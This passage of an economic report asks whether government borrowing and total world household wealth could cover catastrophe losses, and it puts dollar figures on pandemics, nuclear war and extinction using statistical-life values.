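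Forecasts have worsened since April. By October the IMF expected American governments to borrow 8.5 percent of GDP this year (李, *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫*, 2026). The federal government alone collected $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Congressional Budget Office figures in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Its net interest costs rose by $33 billion, or 7 percent, in the first half of that year (CBO, *Monthly Budget Review for March 2026*, 2026). That implies interest of about $500 billion in six months, or around $1 trillion a year, which is more than the capital of all the world's reinsurers.

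The debt equation also explains why debt is rising worldwide. Governments are running a combined primary deficit of about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes estimate that a deficit of 2.6 percent would hold the debt ratio steady. Governments can run a deficit without raising the ratio because growth exceeds the interest rate, by about 2.7 percentage points if debt is 95 percent of GDP. If the interest rate on all that debt rose by one point, the deficit that holds the ratio steady would shrink to about 1.7 percent of GDP. Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, says higher rates require "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt", according to Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026).

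### States that owe more than they own

Public-sector net worth is what the public sector owns minus what it owes. Its assets include land, roads, buildings and shares in companies, and its debts include pensions promised to its employees. By this measure some governments look bankrupt. The American federal government's accounts for September 2024 showed assets of $5.7 trillion and liabilities of $45.5 trillion.

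Investors still lend to it because those accounts leave out its most valuable asset, the power to collect taxes in future. The debt equation gives a rough idea of what that power is worth. If the ratio is steady, then

d = s / (r − g).

A government that can run a primary surplus of 1 percent of GDP forever can support debts of 50 percent of GDP if its interest rate is 2 percentage points above its growth rate, even if it owns no assets. The United States now runs a primary deficit, so its lenders must expect it to raise taxes or cut spending eventually, or expect growth to stay above the interest rate.

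In 2018 the IMF valued the public assets of 31 countries at $101 trillion, or 219 percent of their combined GDP, slightly more than they owed. But governments could use few of those assets to pay for a disaster, because nobody will buy most roads or schools, and a forced sale of land would bring in much less than its recorded value.

Financial assets are easier to sell. Norway's government owes 43 percent of GDP, but its financial assets exceed its debts by 164 percent of GDP, mostly because of a fund that invests the country's oil income. The fund holds mainly shares, so a catastrophe that brought down stock markets would shrink it. Canada's debt is 111 percent of GDP, or 10 percent after subtracting financial assets. Those assets include the reserves of public pension plans, which Canada could spend on a disaster only by taking money that workers expect to retire on.

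### How much more could they borrow?

Fiscal space is the extra amount a government could spend or borrow before lenders, inflation or taxpayers stopped it. Economists usually estimate it by subtracting current debt from an estimated debt limit. In 2010 Jonathan Ostry and colleagues at the IMF found that governments in rich countries had at first responded to rising debt by raising the primary surplus to cover the extra interest, but that this effort weakened as debt got very high. The debt limit is the point at which the surplus can no longer keep up with interest.

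This method gave most countries debt limits of roughly 150 to 250 percent of GDP. The United States now owes 126 percent, so it could borrow about $8 trillion more under the lower limit and about $40 trillion more under the higher one. In 2023 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, put the American limit at about 200 percent of GDP, counting only debt that the government owes to outside investors. That would let it borrow about $32 trillion more.

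Japan's experience gives reason to doubt such estimates. Moody's Analytics used a similar method in 2014 and found that Japan had no fiscal space left. Japanese debt then rose from 203 percent of GDP in 2017 to 229 percent in 2020, and the government still borrowed at rates close to zero. Argentina, by contrast, defaulted in 2001 with debt of little more than half its GDP, largely because it owed the money in dollars.

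A well-known attempt to find a single threshold also failed. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that economies grew much more slowly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found a spreadsheet error and other problems in the calculation, and put average growth above the threshold at 2.2 percent instead of −0.1 percent. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, argued in 2019 that American interest rates had usually been below the growth rate, so extra debt might not require higher taxes.

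Part of the disagreement is about whether that will continue. A deeper problem is that the limit depends on what lenders believe. Suppose a country owes 120 percent of GDP and its voters will accept a primary surplus of up to 4 percent of GDP. If lenders trust the country and charge an interest rate equal to its growth rate, it needs no surplus to keep its debt at 120 percent. If they become nervous and charge 5 percentage points more than that, it needs a surplus of 6 percent, which voters will refuse. Lenders are then right to be nervous, although nothing about the country's economy has changed. Economists can't find the limit by studying the budget alone, because the same budget is consistent with both outcomes.

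The IMF now also publishes measures that don't require a limit. One is debt-at-risk, the level debt could reach if events turn out badly. The IMF (2026) puts it at about 117 percent of world GDP three years from now, roughly 20 points above the middle forecast. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion agency, reports that the IMF's measure of the world's fiscal buffer has dropped from over 1 percent of GDP a decade ago to almost nothing.

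### The Second World War

Governments have raised larger shares of GDP for war than for any other emergency. The US federal government spent about $298 billion in fiscal years 1942 to 1945, or around $5.5 trillion in today's prices. Its annual spending peaked at 43 percent of GDP, which would be almost $14 trillion in today's economy.

Taxes and other revenue paid for about 43 percent of that spending. Congress extended the income tax from a few million people to more than 40 million. The government borrowed most of the rest, and its deficit in 1943 alone was nearly 30 percent of GDP. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, held the interest rate on long-term government bonds at 2.5 percent or below until 1951 by standing ready to buy them. Rationing and price controls held down inflation during the war and left households with little to buy except war bonds.

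By 1946 the federal government owed investors 106 percent of GDP. It never paid most of this back. The debt grew from $242 billion in 1946 to $344 billion in 1974, but it fell to 23 percent of GDP because output and prices rose so much. People who held bonds through the inflation of the late 1940s bore part of the cost of the war.

These sums may overstate what a government could raise after a catastrophe. The war put unemployed Americans to work, output grew by more than half while the government was borrowing, and few bombs fell on American factories. Germany also borrowed enormous amounts from its citizens, but it lost the war and its cities were in ruins. In the 1948 currency reform, West German savers received about 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones.

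### AIG and the banks

Governments promised large sums in the rescues of 2008, but the final cost was much smaller. AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had about $1 trillion in assets. One of its subsidiaries had sold banks protection against losses on bonds, many of which depended on American mortgages. As those bonds lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the contracts required it to hand over cash as security. AIG couldn't sell its assets fast enough to raise that cash.

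On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of nearly 80 percent. AIG lost $99 billion that year. The government's total commitment grew to $182 billion, more than insurers paid for Hurricane Katrina, even after adjusting for inflation. Much of the money went directly to the banks that had bought protection from AIG, and they received full payment. By the end of 2012, the government had sold its last shares and recovered about $23 billion more than it had committed.

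Congress had also authorized $700 billion for a wider rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The Treasury paid out about $440 billion of it, and the Congressional Budget Office later estimated the final cost at about $31 billion. In 2009 the program's inspector general added up the maximum payment under every federal support scheme and got $23.7 trillion, assuming that every loan and guarantee would reach its ceiling and that all the collateral would be worthless. About $3 trillion was outstanding at the time.

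A rescue can be costly even if the government ends up making a profit. If a government guarantees a debt of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of paying all of it, the guarantee is worth at least 10 on the day the government gives it, even though nine times out of ten the government pays nothing. The economist Deborah Lucas valued the American rescues this way in 2019 and put their direct cost at about $500 billion, or 3.5 percent of GDP in 2009.

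In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts and deposits, more than twice its GDP. Ministers hoped the guarantee would calm depositors and cost nothing, but the state eventually put €64 billion into the banks, and its deficit reached about 32 percent of GDP in 2010. Private lenders then asked for interest rates it couldn't afford, so it borrowed €67.5 billion from the IMF and other European countries.

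### The pandemic

COVID-19 hit the budgets of almost every government at once. The world's combined deficit rose from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2019 to 9.5 percent in 2020, then fell to 6.3 percent in 2021. In those two years, governments borrowed nearly $8 trillion more than they would have at the 2019 rate, or about 8.8 percent of a year's GDP. Some of this replaced taxes lost in the recession.

The headline totals were much higher. By the autumn of 2021 the IMF had counted $16.9 trillion in support. About $10.8 trillion of that was extra spending or taxes governments chose not to collect. The remaining $6.1 trillion was loans, guarantees and investments in companies, much of which governments could expect to recover or never pay out. The line between spending and lending wasn't always clear. The United States lent small businesses about $800 billion under its Paycheck Protection Program, then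 forgave more than 90 percent of it.

Rich countries could borrow and spend far more than poor ones. American government spending rose from 36 percent of GDP in 2019 to 45 percent in 2020, and average debt in advanced economies rose by 18 percentage points of GDP in a single year. In low-income countries the average deficit rose only from 3.7 to 5.0 percent of GDP. Their people needed help at least as badly, but few investors would lend these governments more at interest rates they could afford.

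Central banks made the borrowing easier by buying a large part of the new bonds with newly created money. The debt ratio then fell from 97 percent of world GDP in 2020 to 89 percent in 2022, as economies recovered and prices rose. US consumer prices rose about 14 percent over 2021 and 2022, so holders of long-term bonds paid for part of the response, as they had in the 1940s.

Debt is already back above 95 percent. Governments have also had to renew old debts at higher rates. Their annual interest bill has grown by around $1 trillion in four years, from 2 percent to nearly 3 percent of world GDP. In low-income countries, interest now takes more than 15 percent of tax revenue.

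### A range for all governments together

Government borrowing in the pandemic gives a cautious estimate of what governments could raise for one event. Borrowing another 8.8 percent of GDP today would raise about $11 trillion. That would add about a tenth to world public debt, which was $99.2 trillion in the IMF's latest annual count, as reported by Pakistan Today.

A more generous estimate is that governments could borrow until their debt returned to its record high. That was 132 percent of world GDP, just after the Second World War, according to Reuters' *IMF sounds alarm about high global public debt, urges countries to build buffers* (2025). The record is 37 percentage points above the current level, which leaves room for about $44 trillion of new debt. A harm of $100 trillion would exceed the cautious estimate by about 1 order of magnitude and the generous one by about 0.4. Both estimates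 depend on the world economy still working and investors still wanting government bonds.

### When lenders lose confidence

Investors can quickly change their minds about lending to a government, as they did with Britain. The government had run a deficit of 12.9 percent of GDP in 2020 without difficulty. On September 23, 2022, a new government announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, less than 2 percent of GDP, with no plan to pay for them and no forecast from the official budget watchdog. Within days the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4 percent to about 5 percent.

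Pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse. Many had used borrowed money to increase their holdings of government bonds, known as gilts. As prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped this forced selling by offering to buy up to £65 billion of gilts. It bought only £19.3 billion and later sold them at a profit. The government canceled most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned.

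Lenders had accepted a far larger deficit during the pandemic, when inflation was low, the need was obvious and the Bank of England was buying bonds. By 2022 inflation was around 10 percent and the Bank was preparing to sell bonds. A government that had to pay for a catastrophe would have a better reason to borrow than Truss did. But it might well face similar inflation, because a disaster that destroys factories or cuts off energy leaves people with fewer goods to buy. Its central bank would then have to choose between supporting the bond market and controlling prices.

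### When the loss exceeds the economy

Small countries have suffered losses larger than their annual GDP. Hurricane Maria hit the Caribbean island of Dominica in September 2017 and did about $1.3 billion of damage, or 226 percent of GDP. The government had bought cover from a regional insurance pool, which paid it about $19 million, or 1.5 percent of the damage. Foreign governments and development banks helped pay for rebuilding, and residents bore much of the loss.

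Grenada lost about twice its GDP to Hurricane Ivan in 2004 and could not keep up payments on its debts. It restructured them, then defaulted again in 2013 and restructured a second time. Its newer bonds contain a clause that lets it postpone payments after a severe hurricane, and it used the clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. Such a clause frees cash when a government most needs it, but the lenders must be able to wait for their money.

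Ukraine has kept up a much larger effort with outside help. Russia's invasion in 2022 cut Ukraine's output by more than a quarter, yet government spending rose from 41 percent of GDP in 2021 to 75 percent in 2025. The 2025 deficit was 23 percent of GDP, even with foreign grants counted as revenue. Allied governments supplied most of the money that Ukraine could not raise at home.

Without such help, a government's revenue can fall even faster than the country's income. Lebanon's banks and currency collapsed in 2019 and 2020. Government revenue fell from 20.7 percent of GDP in 2019 to 5.4 percent in 2022, and GDP was shrinking too. The state cut its spending as a share of GDP by more than half while its citizens were losing their savings.

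A catastrophe that permanently shrinks the economy reduces fiscal space in the same way that an accident reduces the value of the company that caused it. Suppose lenders will accept debts of up to λ times GDP. A country has a GDP of Y and debts of D, and the catastrophe destroys a fraction f of its GDP. The most it can still borrow is

λ(1 − f)Y − D.

If the limit is 200 percent of GDP, the United States has room to borrow about $24 trillion today. After a permanent fall of 20 percent in GDP, it would have room for about $11 trillion. After a fall of 37 percent, it would have none, even before paying anything to victims. Inflation could restore some room by reducing the real value of the old debt, but the people who hold that debt would bear the loss.

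All the countries that recovered from losses on this scale had lenders or donors whose own economies were intact. Dominica's damage was about a thousandth of one percent of world GDP. If a catastrophe struck every large economy in the same month, each government would be trying to sell bonds when banks, pension funds and foreign governments needed cash themselves. Central banks could still buy the bonds, so governments would have money, but there might not be enough goods to buy with it. A country can import cement and medicine after a hurricane, but the world can use only what its surviving workers and factories produce.

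## Total world wealth as an upper bound

Insurers, companies and governments get their money from people, who buy policies and shares, lend their savings and pay taxes. The combined wealth of the world's households therefore seems to be an upper bound on what anyone could pay for a catastrophe. Recent estimates put it at about $560 trillion, some 700 times the capital of all reinsurers and nearly five times what the world produces in a year. A harm of $100 trillion is smaller than this total, with a gap of −0.7 orders of magnitude. The world might still be unable to pay for it, because most of this wealth is the estimated price of homes, land and shares, and its owners could hand over only a small part of it quickly.

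### Adding up four bands

The *Global Wealth Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Swiss bank UBS, is a common source for figures on world wealth. It sorts the adults of 56 countries and territories into four bands by their wealth at the end of 2025.

| Wealth per adult | Adults, millions | Combined wealth, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 1,620 | 3.2 |
| $10,000–100,000 | 1,580 | 63.2 |
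| $100,000–1 million | 588 | 200.7 |
| Over $1 million | 58 | 250.6 |
| Total | 3,846 | 517.7 |

UBS believes that these places hold over 92 percent of the world's wealth. Dividing $517.7 trillion by 0.92 gives $563 trillion for the whole world, or slightly less if the true share is higher. (UBS's regional table adds up to only $492 trillion, apparently because of a mistake. It gives the Americas $185 trillion, but also 40.6 percent of the total, which would be $210 trillion.)

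Nearly half of this wealth belongs to 58 million millionaires. The 3.2 billion adults with less than $100,000 own about $21,000 on average, so taking everything they have would raise only an eighth of the total.

UBS counts what private individuals own, mainly homes and financial assets, minus their debts. It includes private pension funds, but not state pensions unless the state has set aside the money for them. It leaves out people's future earnings and everything that governments own and owe.

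The total grew by 10.8 percent in 2025, partly because the dollar fell. The euro rose by almost 9 percent against the dollar that year, so a house in Munich whose price in euros stayed the same was worth almost 9 percent more in dollars. Western Europe's wealth was $113 trillion, but would have been roughly $104 trillion at the previous year's exchange rates, if the region's other currencies rose as much as the euro. The extra $9 trillion would help to pay a court award in dollars, but it would not pay for more houses to be built in Munich.

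### Why other totals differ

The consulting firm McKinsey puts household wealth at $570 trillion for the same year. The two totals are closer to each other than their components are. For American households, McKinsey's *Household wealth watch* reports $175 trillion, while UBS's figures imply about $185 trillion.

McKinsey also adds the wealth of governments and companies, which brings its total to $600 trillion. Their wealth adds little because many governments owe nearly as much as they own, and a company's value belongs to its shareholders. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) finds more public wealth than McKinsey does. It puts private wealth at 546 percent of the world's yearly net output, and private and public wealth together at 627 percent. Net output is GDP minus the wear and tear on buildings and machines. If wear and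 tear equals about a sixth of GDP, total wealth is about $620 trillion, of which governments own about $80 trillion. Much of the public share is in China, where the state owns around a third of national wealth. In North America, governments owe more than they own.

The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) defines wealth much more broadly, because it is meant to show whether countries are using up the things that produce their income. It includes forests, farmland, fish stocks and minerals, which made up 8 percent of the world's wealth in 2020. Buildings, machines and other produced assets made up 32 percent. The remaining 60 percent was human capital, the value today of what the current workforce will earn over the rest of its working life.

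The World Bank discounts future income at 4 percent a year, so if a worker will earn $50,000 a year for another 30 years, those earnings are worth about $865,000 today. At 2 percent they would be worth $1.1 million, so the estimate of total wealth depends heavily on the discount rate. An earlier edition of the World Bank's report put the world's wealth at $1,143 trillion in 2014, according to tralac's *World Bank report finds rise in global wealth but inequality persists*. That is about $1,550 trillion in 2025 prices.

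| Estimate | What it counts | $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, scaled up to the world | Households | about 560 |
| McKinsey | Households | 570 |
| McKinsey | Households, companies and governments | 600 |
| Bauluz and colleagues, converted to dollars | Households and governments | about 620 |
| World Bank, 2014 in 2025 prices | All of these, plus more natural capital and future earnings | about 1,550 |

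The narrower estimates better measure what people could pay soon. Workers can pay damages from future earnings only as they earn them, since their skills "cannot be bundled together and sold off to the highest bidder", as the World Bank puts it. Governments mostly tax those same earnings, so adding human capital to a government's ability to raise taxes would count much of the same money twice.

### Why the layers cannot be added

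Adding household wealth to the capital of insurers, the value of companies and the borrowing power of governments gives the wrong total, as a small example shows. The example world has some households, one company and one government. Its only real assets are homes worth 50, a factory worth 40 and a road worth 10, or 100 in total.

| | Real assets | Financial assets | Owes | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
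| Households | 50 | 55 | 0 | 105 |
| Company | 40 | 0 | 10 to bondholders, 30 to shareholders | 0 |
| Government | 10 | 0 | 15 to bondholders | −5 |
| World | 100 | 55 | 55 | 100 |

The households own all the shares and bonds, so their financial assets come to 55. National accountants treat shares as something a company owes to its owners, so the company has no wealth of its own. Adding the households' 105, the company's equity of 30 and the government's borrowing of 15 gives 150, although total wealth is only 100.

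*Estimation of Global Wealth Aggregates in WID.world* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by defining a country's wealth as private plus public wealth. It doesn't add companies separately, because private wealth already includes the market value of shares and corporate bonds.

The real world has many more layers of ownership. For example, a teacher's pension fund might put one dollar into an index fund, which uses it to buy Nvidia shares. The index fund owns a dollar of shares and owes a dollar to the pension fund. The pension fund owns a dollar of the index fund and owes a dollar to the teacher. The teacher has a pension worth a dollar and owes nothing. Their assets add up to $3, but subtracting the $2 they owe one another leaves only the teacher's dollar. The same subtraction reduces the nearly $1,800 trillion of assets on McKinsey's global balance sheet to $600 trillion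 of wealth.

Now suppose Nvidia causes an accident, and paying the victims takes away 60 percent of its value. The teacher's pension falls to 40 cents. If the government then taxes the pension to help the same victims, it can collect at most 40 cents. The victims can never get more than a dollar from the two sources together. (Some pension funds promise a fixed income whatever happens to their investments. In that case the employer, or the taxpayer if the employer is a state, has to make up the 60 cents.)

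Pension funds also own government debt, catastrophe bonds and shares in reinsurers. So the household total already includes the roughly $2 trillion of capital at reinsurers and American property and casualty insurers, the $18 trillion market value of the seven largest AI companies outside OpenAI, and most of the $99 trillion of public debt. If governments borrowed another $44 trillion to pay victims, most of it would have to come from the same households, directly or through their banks and pension funds.

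### If everyone sold at once

Owners can usually turn wealth into cash because somebody else wants to buy it. If every household tried to sell in the same month, nobody would be left to buy. Even a much smaller sale would overwhelm some markets. Americans buy about 4 million existing homes a year, out of a stock of nearly 150 million, so selling them all at that pace would take over 35 years.

McKinsey estimates that real estate equals about half of households' net wealth, shares and investment funds about a quarter, bonds and pensions a fifth, and currency and deposits another fifth. Households also owe debts equal to 15 percent of their net wealth.

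The currency and deposits come to about $114 trillion, but banks have lent most of the deposited money to homebuyers, companies and governments. To pay all its depositors at once, a bank would have to call in those loans, and the borrowers would have to sell their homes and factories. A central bank could create enough money to pay the depositors, but prices would rise as they spent it.

UBS uses a looser definition of liquid wealth, which includes shares, investment funds and voluntary pension savings as well as cash. By that definition, almost half of Americans' net wealth is liquid. In the least liquid of the eight countries UBS compares, the share is about a quarter. But to spend any of this wealth except the cash, its owners would have to find buyers.

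Share prices also depend heavily on expected profits, and not only at AI companies. US company shares are worth 3.7 times GDP and 2.4 times the companies' net assets. GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, so the shares are worth roughly $115 trillion and the net assets $48 trillion, if both ratios cover the same companies. No recorded assets back the other $67 trillion or so, and McKinsey warns that disappointment about AI could bring down US share prices.

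### Moving wealth and replacing it

Compensation transfers ownership but does not by itself replace what was lost. If a fire destroyed 200 of a town's 1,000 houses, a court could give the victims a one-fifth share of every surviving house, and each family would then own the same amount. But the town would still have only 800 houses, and some families would have to share until builders replaced the other 200.

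A large transfer of wealth within a country is possible if owners have long enough to pay. After the Second World War, millions of West Germans had lost their homes to bombing or expulsion, while others had lost almost nothing. A 1952 law charged those who still had property half the assessed value of what they had owned in 1948, above certain allowances, and used the money to compensate those who had lost theirs. Owners could pay in installments over about 30 years, so most paid out of income instead of selling their property. A similar levy on all the world's households would raise half of $570 trillion, or $9.5 trillion a year for 30 years, which is about 8 percent of today's annual world GDP. It would need a world authority able to collect it, and payers whose incomes survived the catastrophe.

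How fast the world could replace real losses depends on how much it produces and saves. McKinsey puts household wealth at 4.8 times world GDP, which implies a GDP of about $119 trillion. The world saves and invests a little over a quarter of this, or roughly $32 trillion a year. About $20 trillion of that replaces assets that wear out, which leaves about $12 trillion for additional ones.

McKinsey's wealth figures imply a lower number. Household wealth grew by $40 trillion in 2025, but only 20 percent of the increase, or $8 trillion, came from net new investment. The rest came from inflation and higher prices for things people already owned. Net new investment had averaged 30 percent of the increase since 2000, according to Axios' *The world is richer than ever* (2026). So in a normal year, the world could rebuild about $10 trillion of lost assets if it put off all other net new investment.

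In an emergency, people could consume less and build more. If they shifted another 20 percent of GDP from consumption to building, the pace would rise to about $34 trillion a year, but private and government consumption would have to fall by more than a quarter. The table compares the two speeds, starting from McKinsey's figure of $620 trillion for all the world's real assets.

| Real assets destroyed | Normal saving | Emergency saving |
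|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 year | 4 months |
| $62 trillion (a tenth) | 6 years | 2 years |
| $310 trillion (half) | 31 years | 9 years |

These times assume that the economy keeps producing as much as before, which is unrealistic for the last row. Economists often assume that output varies with the cube root of capital if the number of workers stays the same. Losing half the capital would then cut output by about a fifth. But the world would also have half as many buildings and machines to maintain. A simple calculation with both effects gives about 26 years instead of 31.

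The table is also optimistic for large losses that come all at once, because extra spending mostly raises prices if the disaster has cut off electricity or closed ports.

Land complicates the estimate in both directions. French households own homes worth €8.5 trillion, including €3.7 trillion for the land underneath, according to the French accounts that Bauluz and colleagues use as an example. A fire leaves the land in place, so rebuilding costs much less than the homes' market value. But if an accident contaminates the land, saving more cannot replace it.

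Saving cannot replace people either. Raising and training children to replace a lost generation of engineers or doctors takes about 25 years, and money can do little to shorten this.

### How much of a bound it is

Total wealth is still a limit on one kind of payment. At any moment, people cannot transfer more than they own. The true limit is lower, because the catastrophe reduces the value of what they own and because some of them are victims themselves. If victims own a share v of the world's wealth W, and the event destroys a fraction f of everyone else's, the most that the others could transfer is

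(1 − v)(1 − f)W.

If W is $570 trillion, v is 20 percent and f is 30 percent, the limit is $319 trillion, which widens the gap for any given harm by 0.25 orders of magnitude. If everyone is a victim, v is 1 and the limit is zero. People could still share the surviving wealth more fairly, but nobody unharmed would be left to pay for the losses.

The limit could be higher than present wealth, because the world will keep producing things after that wealth has worn out. Suppose all future generations agreed to give up a fraction p of world output Y each year. By the same formula as for a government's future surpluses, that promise is worth pY / (r − g) today, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate. If p is 10 percent, Y is $119 trillion, r is 5 percent and g is 3 percent, the promise is worth $595 trillion, slightly more than all the household wealth in the world. Adding it would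 roughly double the bound and narrow the gap by 0.3 orders of magnitude. The true improvement is smaller, because share prices already include some of that future output as expected profit.

This objection holds when victims can wait for payment. Asbestos claimants received money that companies and insurers earned decades after the exposure, and the West German levy worked in much the same way. But the world as a whole has no one to borrow from, so it cannot repair a hospital in 2027 with cement that factories will make in 2050.

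The promise is also worth less if the catastrophe damages the economy. If output falls by half and never grows again, while the interest rate stays at 5 percent, a tenth of all future output is worth $119 trillion instead of $595 trillion.

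## Dollar figures for civilization-scale harm and the size of the gap

Economists have put dollar figures on many real and hypothetical catastrophes, from a few trillion dollars for a large cyberattack to tens of quadrillions for human extinction (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The lower figures mostly count lost output, while the higher ones also put a value on each death. When a catastrophe kills a large share of the world's people, the value placed on those deaths makes up most of the total. The world's household wealth is $570 trillion, which is more than a hundred times the lowest figure but less than a hundredth of the highest.

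### What COVID-19 cost

The economists Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic that it would cost the United States more than $16 trillion, or about 90 percent of a year's GDP. They add up four kinds of harm in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*.

| Harm | Calculation | $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Shortfall in GDP, 2020 to 2030 | 7.6 |
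| Deaths | 625,000 × $7 million | 4.4 |
| Lasting illness | 3.2 million survivors of severe disease × 1/3 with complications × 35% of $7 million | 2.6 |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults × $20,000 | 1.6 |

Lost output makes up less than half of the total. That estimate was probably too high, because by 2024 rich economies had returned to the level of activity forecast before the pandemic, according to the IMF. The estimate for deaths was much too low. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that COVID-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, which at $7 million each comes to $9.1 trillion. These errors roughly cancel out. The Institute for Progress' *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the calculation with newer data and again got about $16 trillion, with a range of $10–22 trillion.

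The IMF's estimates for the whole world count only lost output, which is the gap between its latest GDP forecast and its pre-pandemic one, added up over several years. In October 2020 the estimate was $28 trillion over about five years, according to The Independent. A few months later it was $22 trillion for 2020 to 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Global GDP could be slashed by $22 trillion between 2020 and 2025*. By April 2022 it had fallen to $13.8 trillion by 2024, according to Moneim (2022), in *Global output loss from COVID-19 to hit $13.8 tln by 2024*. The last estimate is lower partly because it covers a shorter period and partly because the world recovered faster than the IMF had feared.

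Official statistics record more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide. Valuing each death at $1 million would add $7 trillion to the lost output, and using $10 million would add $70 trillion. The total therefore depends mainly on the value economists assign to each death, even for a catastrophe they have studied closely.

### Scenarios from Lloyd's and Cambridge

The Lloyd's insurance market and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modeled several hypothetical catastrophes. They estimate the lost output at three levels of severity, then average the estimates, giving more weight to the likelier levels. Lloyd's (2024) estimates that a new human pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion over five years and that a war that disrupted world trade would cost $14.5 trillion. Lloyd's (2023) puts the cost of widespread harvest failures and water shortages at $5 trillion. Lloyd's also estimates losses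 of $3.5 trillion from a cyberattack on a major payments system and $2.4 trillion from an extreme solar storm.

The estimates behind these averages range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion for the pandemic and from $7.8 trillion to $50 trillion for the war. Even $41.7 trillion is only 6.4 percent of what the world produces in five years. Lloyd's also gives an "expected loss" of $396 billion for the pandemic, which is the average loss multiplied by the chance of the pandemic happening within five years. That implies a chance of about 3 percent.

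These scenarios measure harm by GDP, so a death counts only to the extent that it reduces output. A disease that killed mostly retired people could cause only a small measured loss. The war scenario includes severe damage to infrastructure in the region of the fighting, but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### The value of a statistical life

To count deaths directly, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a device that cuts their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one of them survives who would otherwise have died. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. In general it is

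v = w / Δp,

where w is what each person would pay and Δp is the reduction in risk. Much of the evidence comes from wages, since dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones.

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. The health department's central value for 2026 is $14.1 million, within a range of $6.6–21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The transport department's value rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 (US Department of Transportation, *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021).

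People in poorer countries can't afford to pay as much for safety. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, the 2015 American figure of $9.6 million implies the following averages.

| Countries | Value of a statistical life, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Low income | $107,000 |
| Lower-middle income | $420,000 |
| Upper-middle income | $1.2 million |
| High income | $6.4 million |

The estimates ranged from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. These numbers are uncertain because economists know less about how much people in poorer countries value reducing their risk of death (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*). Governments don't always follow the formula. Britain's transport department used $2.3 million in 2015, when scaling by income would have given $7.4 million.

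The differences between countries reflect what people can pay, and few would conclude that one life in Bermuda is worth 400 in Burundi. Using the same value for everyone avoids that implication. A range of $1 million to $10 million seems reasonable for the world. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that the White House budget office has cited the same range for academic results in its guidance to agencies.

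About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If each life is valued at $1 million, the deaths of all of them would be a harm of $8.2 quadrillion. At $10 million each, the harm would be $82 quadrillion. Scaling the value of a life by income gives a total between the two. The American value in 2015 was about 172 times average income, and 172 times world GDP of $120 trillion is about $21 quadrillion, or $2.5 million per person.

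### Pandemics, nuclear war and bioterrorism

The same method gives rough figures for catastrophes that would kill many people but not everyone. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions, probably at least 1 percent of the world's population. A disease that killed 1 percent today would cause 82 million deaths, a harm of $82 trillion at $1 million per death. That is twice the loss in the most extreme Lloyd's pandemic scenario, even without counting lost output.

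No widely accepted dollar figure seems to exist for the harm from a large nuclear war. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly of hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Valued at $1 million each, 5 billion deaths come to $5 quadrillion. Destroying every building, machine and plot of land in the world would add at most $620 trillion, about an eighth as much.

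Richard Posner, then a federal judge and a prominent scholar of law and economics, made similar calculations in the 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Posner imagined terrorists releasing a disease that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million each, the deaths cost $700 trillion. According to *Reason* magazine, Posner added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion.

### Posner's $600 trillion for extinction

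Posner's figure for human extinction was lower, at $600 trillion. According to Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, Posner started with the 6 billion people then alive, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and multiplied by only $50,000 per life. If lives that never begin count as a loss, including everyone who might ever live would make the figure far larger.

The $50,000 was one hundredth of a conventional value for a life. Posner thought such a reduction was right for any risk of death below one in a million, and a large asteroid or a particle accelerator accident seemed less likely than that. A smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people was more likely, so he valued those lives at $2 million each and put the harm at $3 quadrillion. Oddly, this made his figure for the death of a quarter of humanity five times his figure for the death of everyone.

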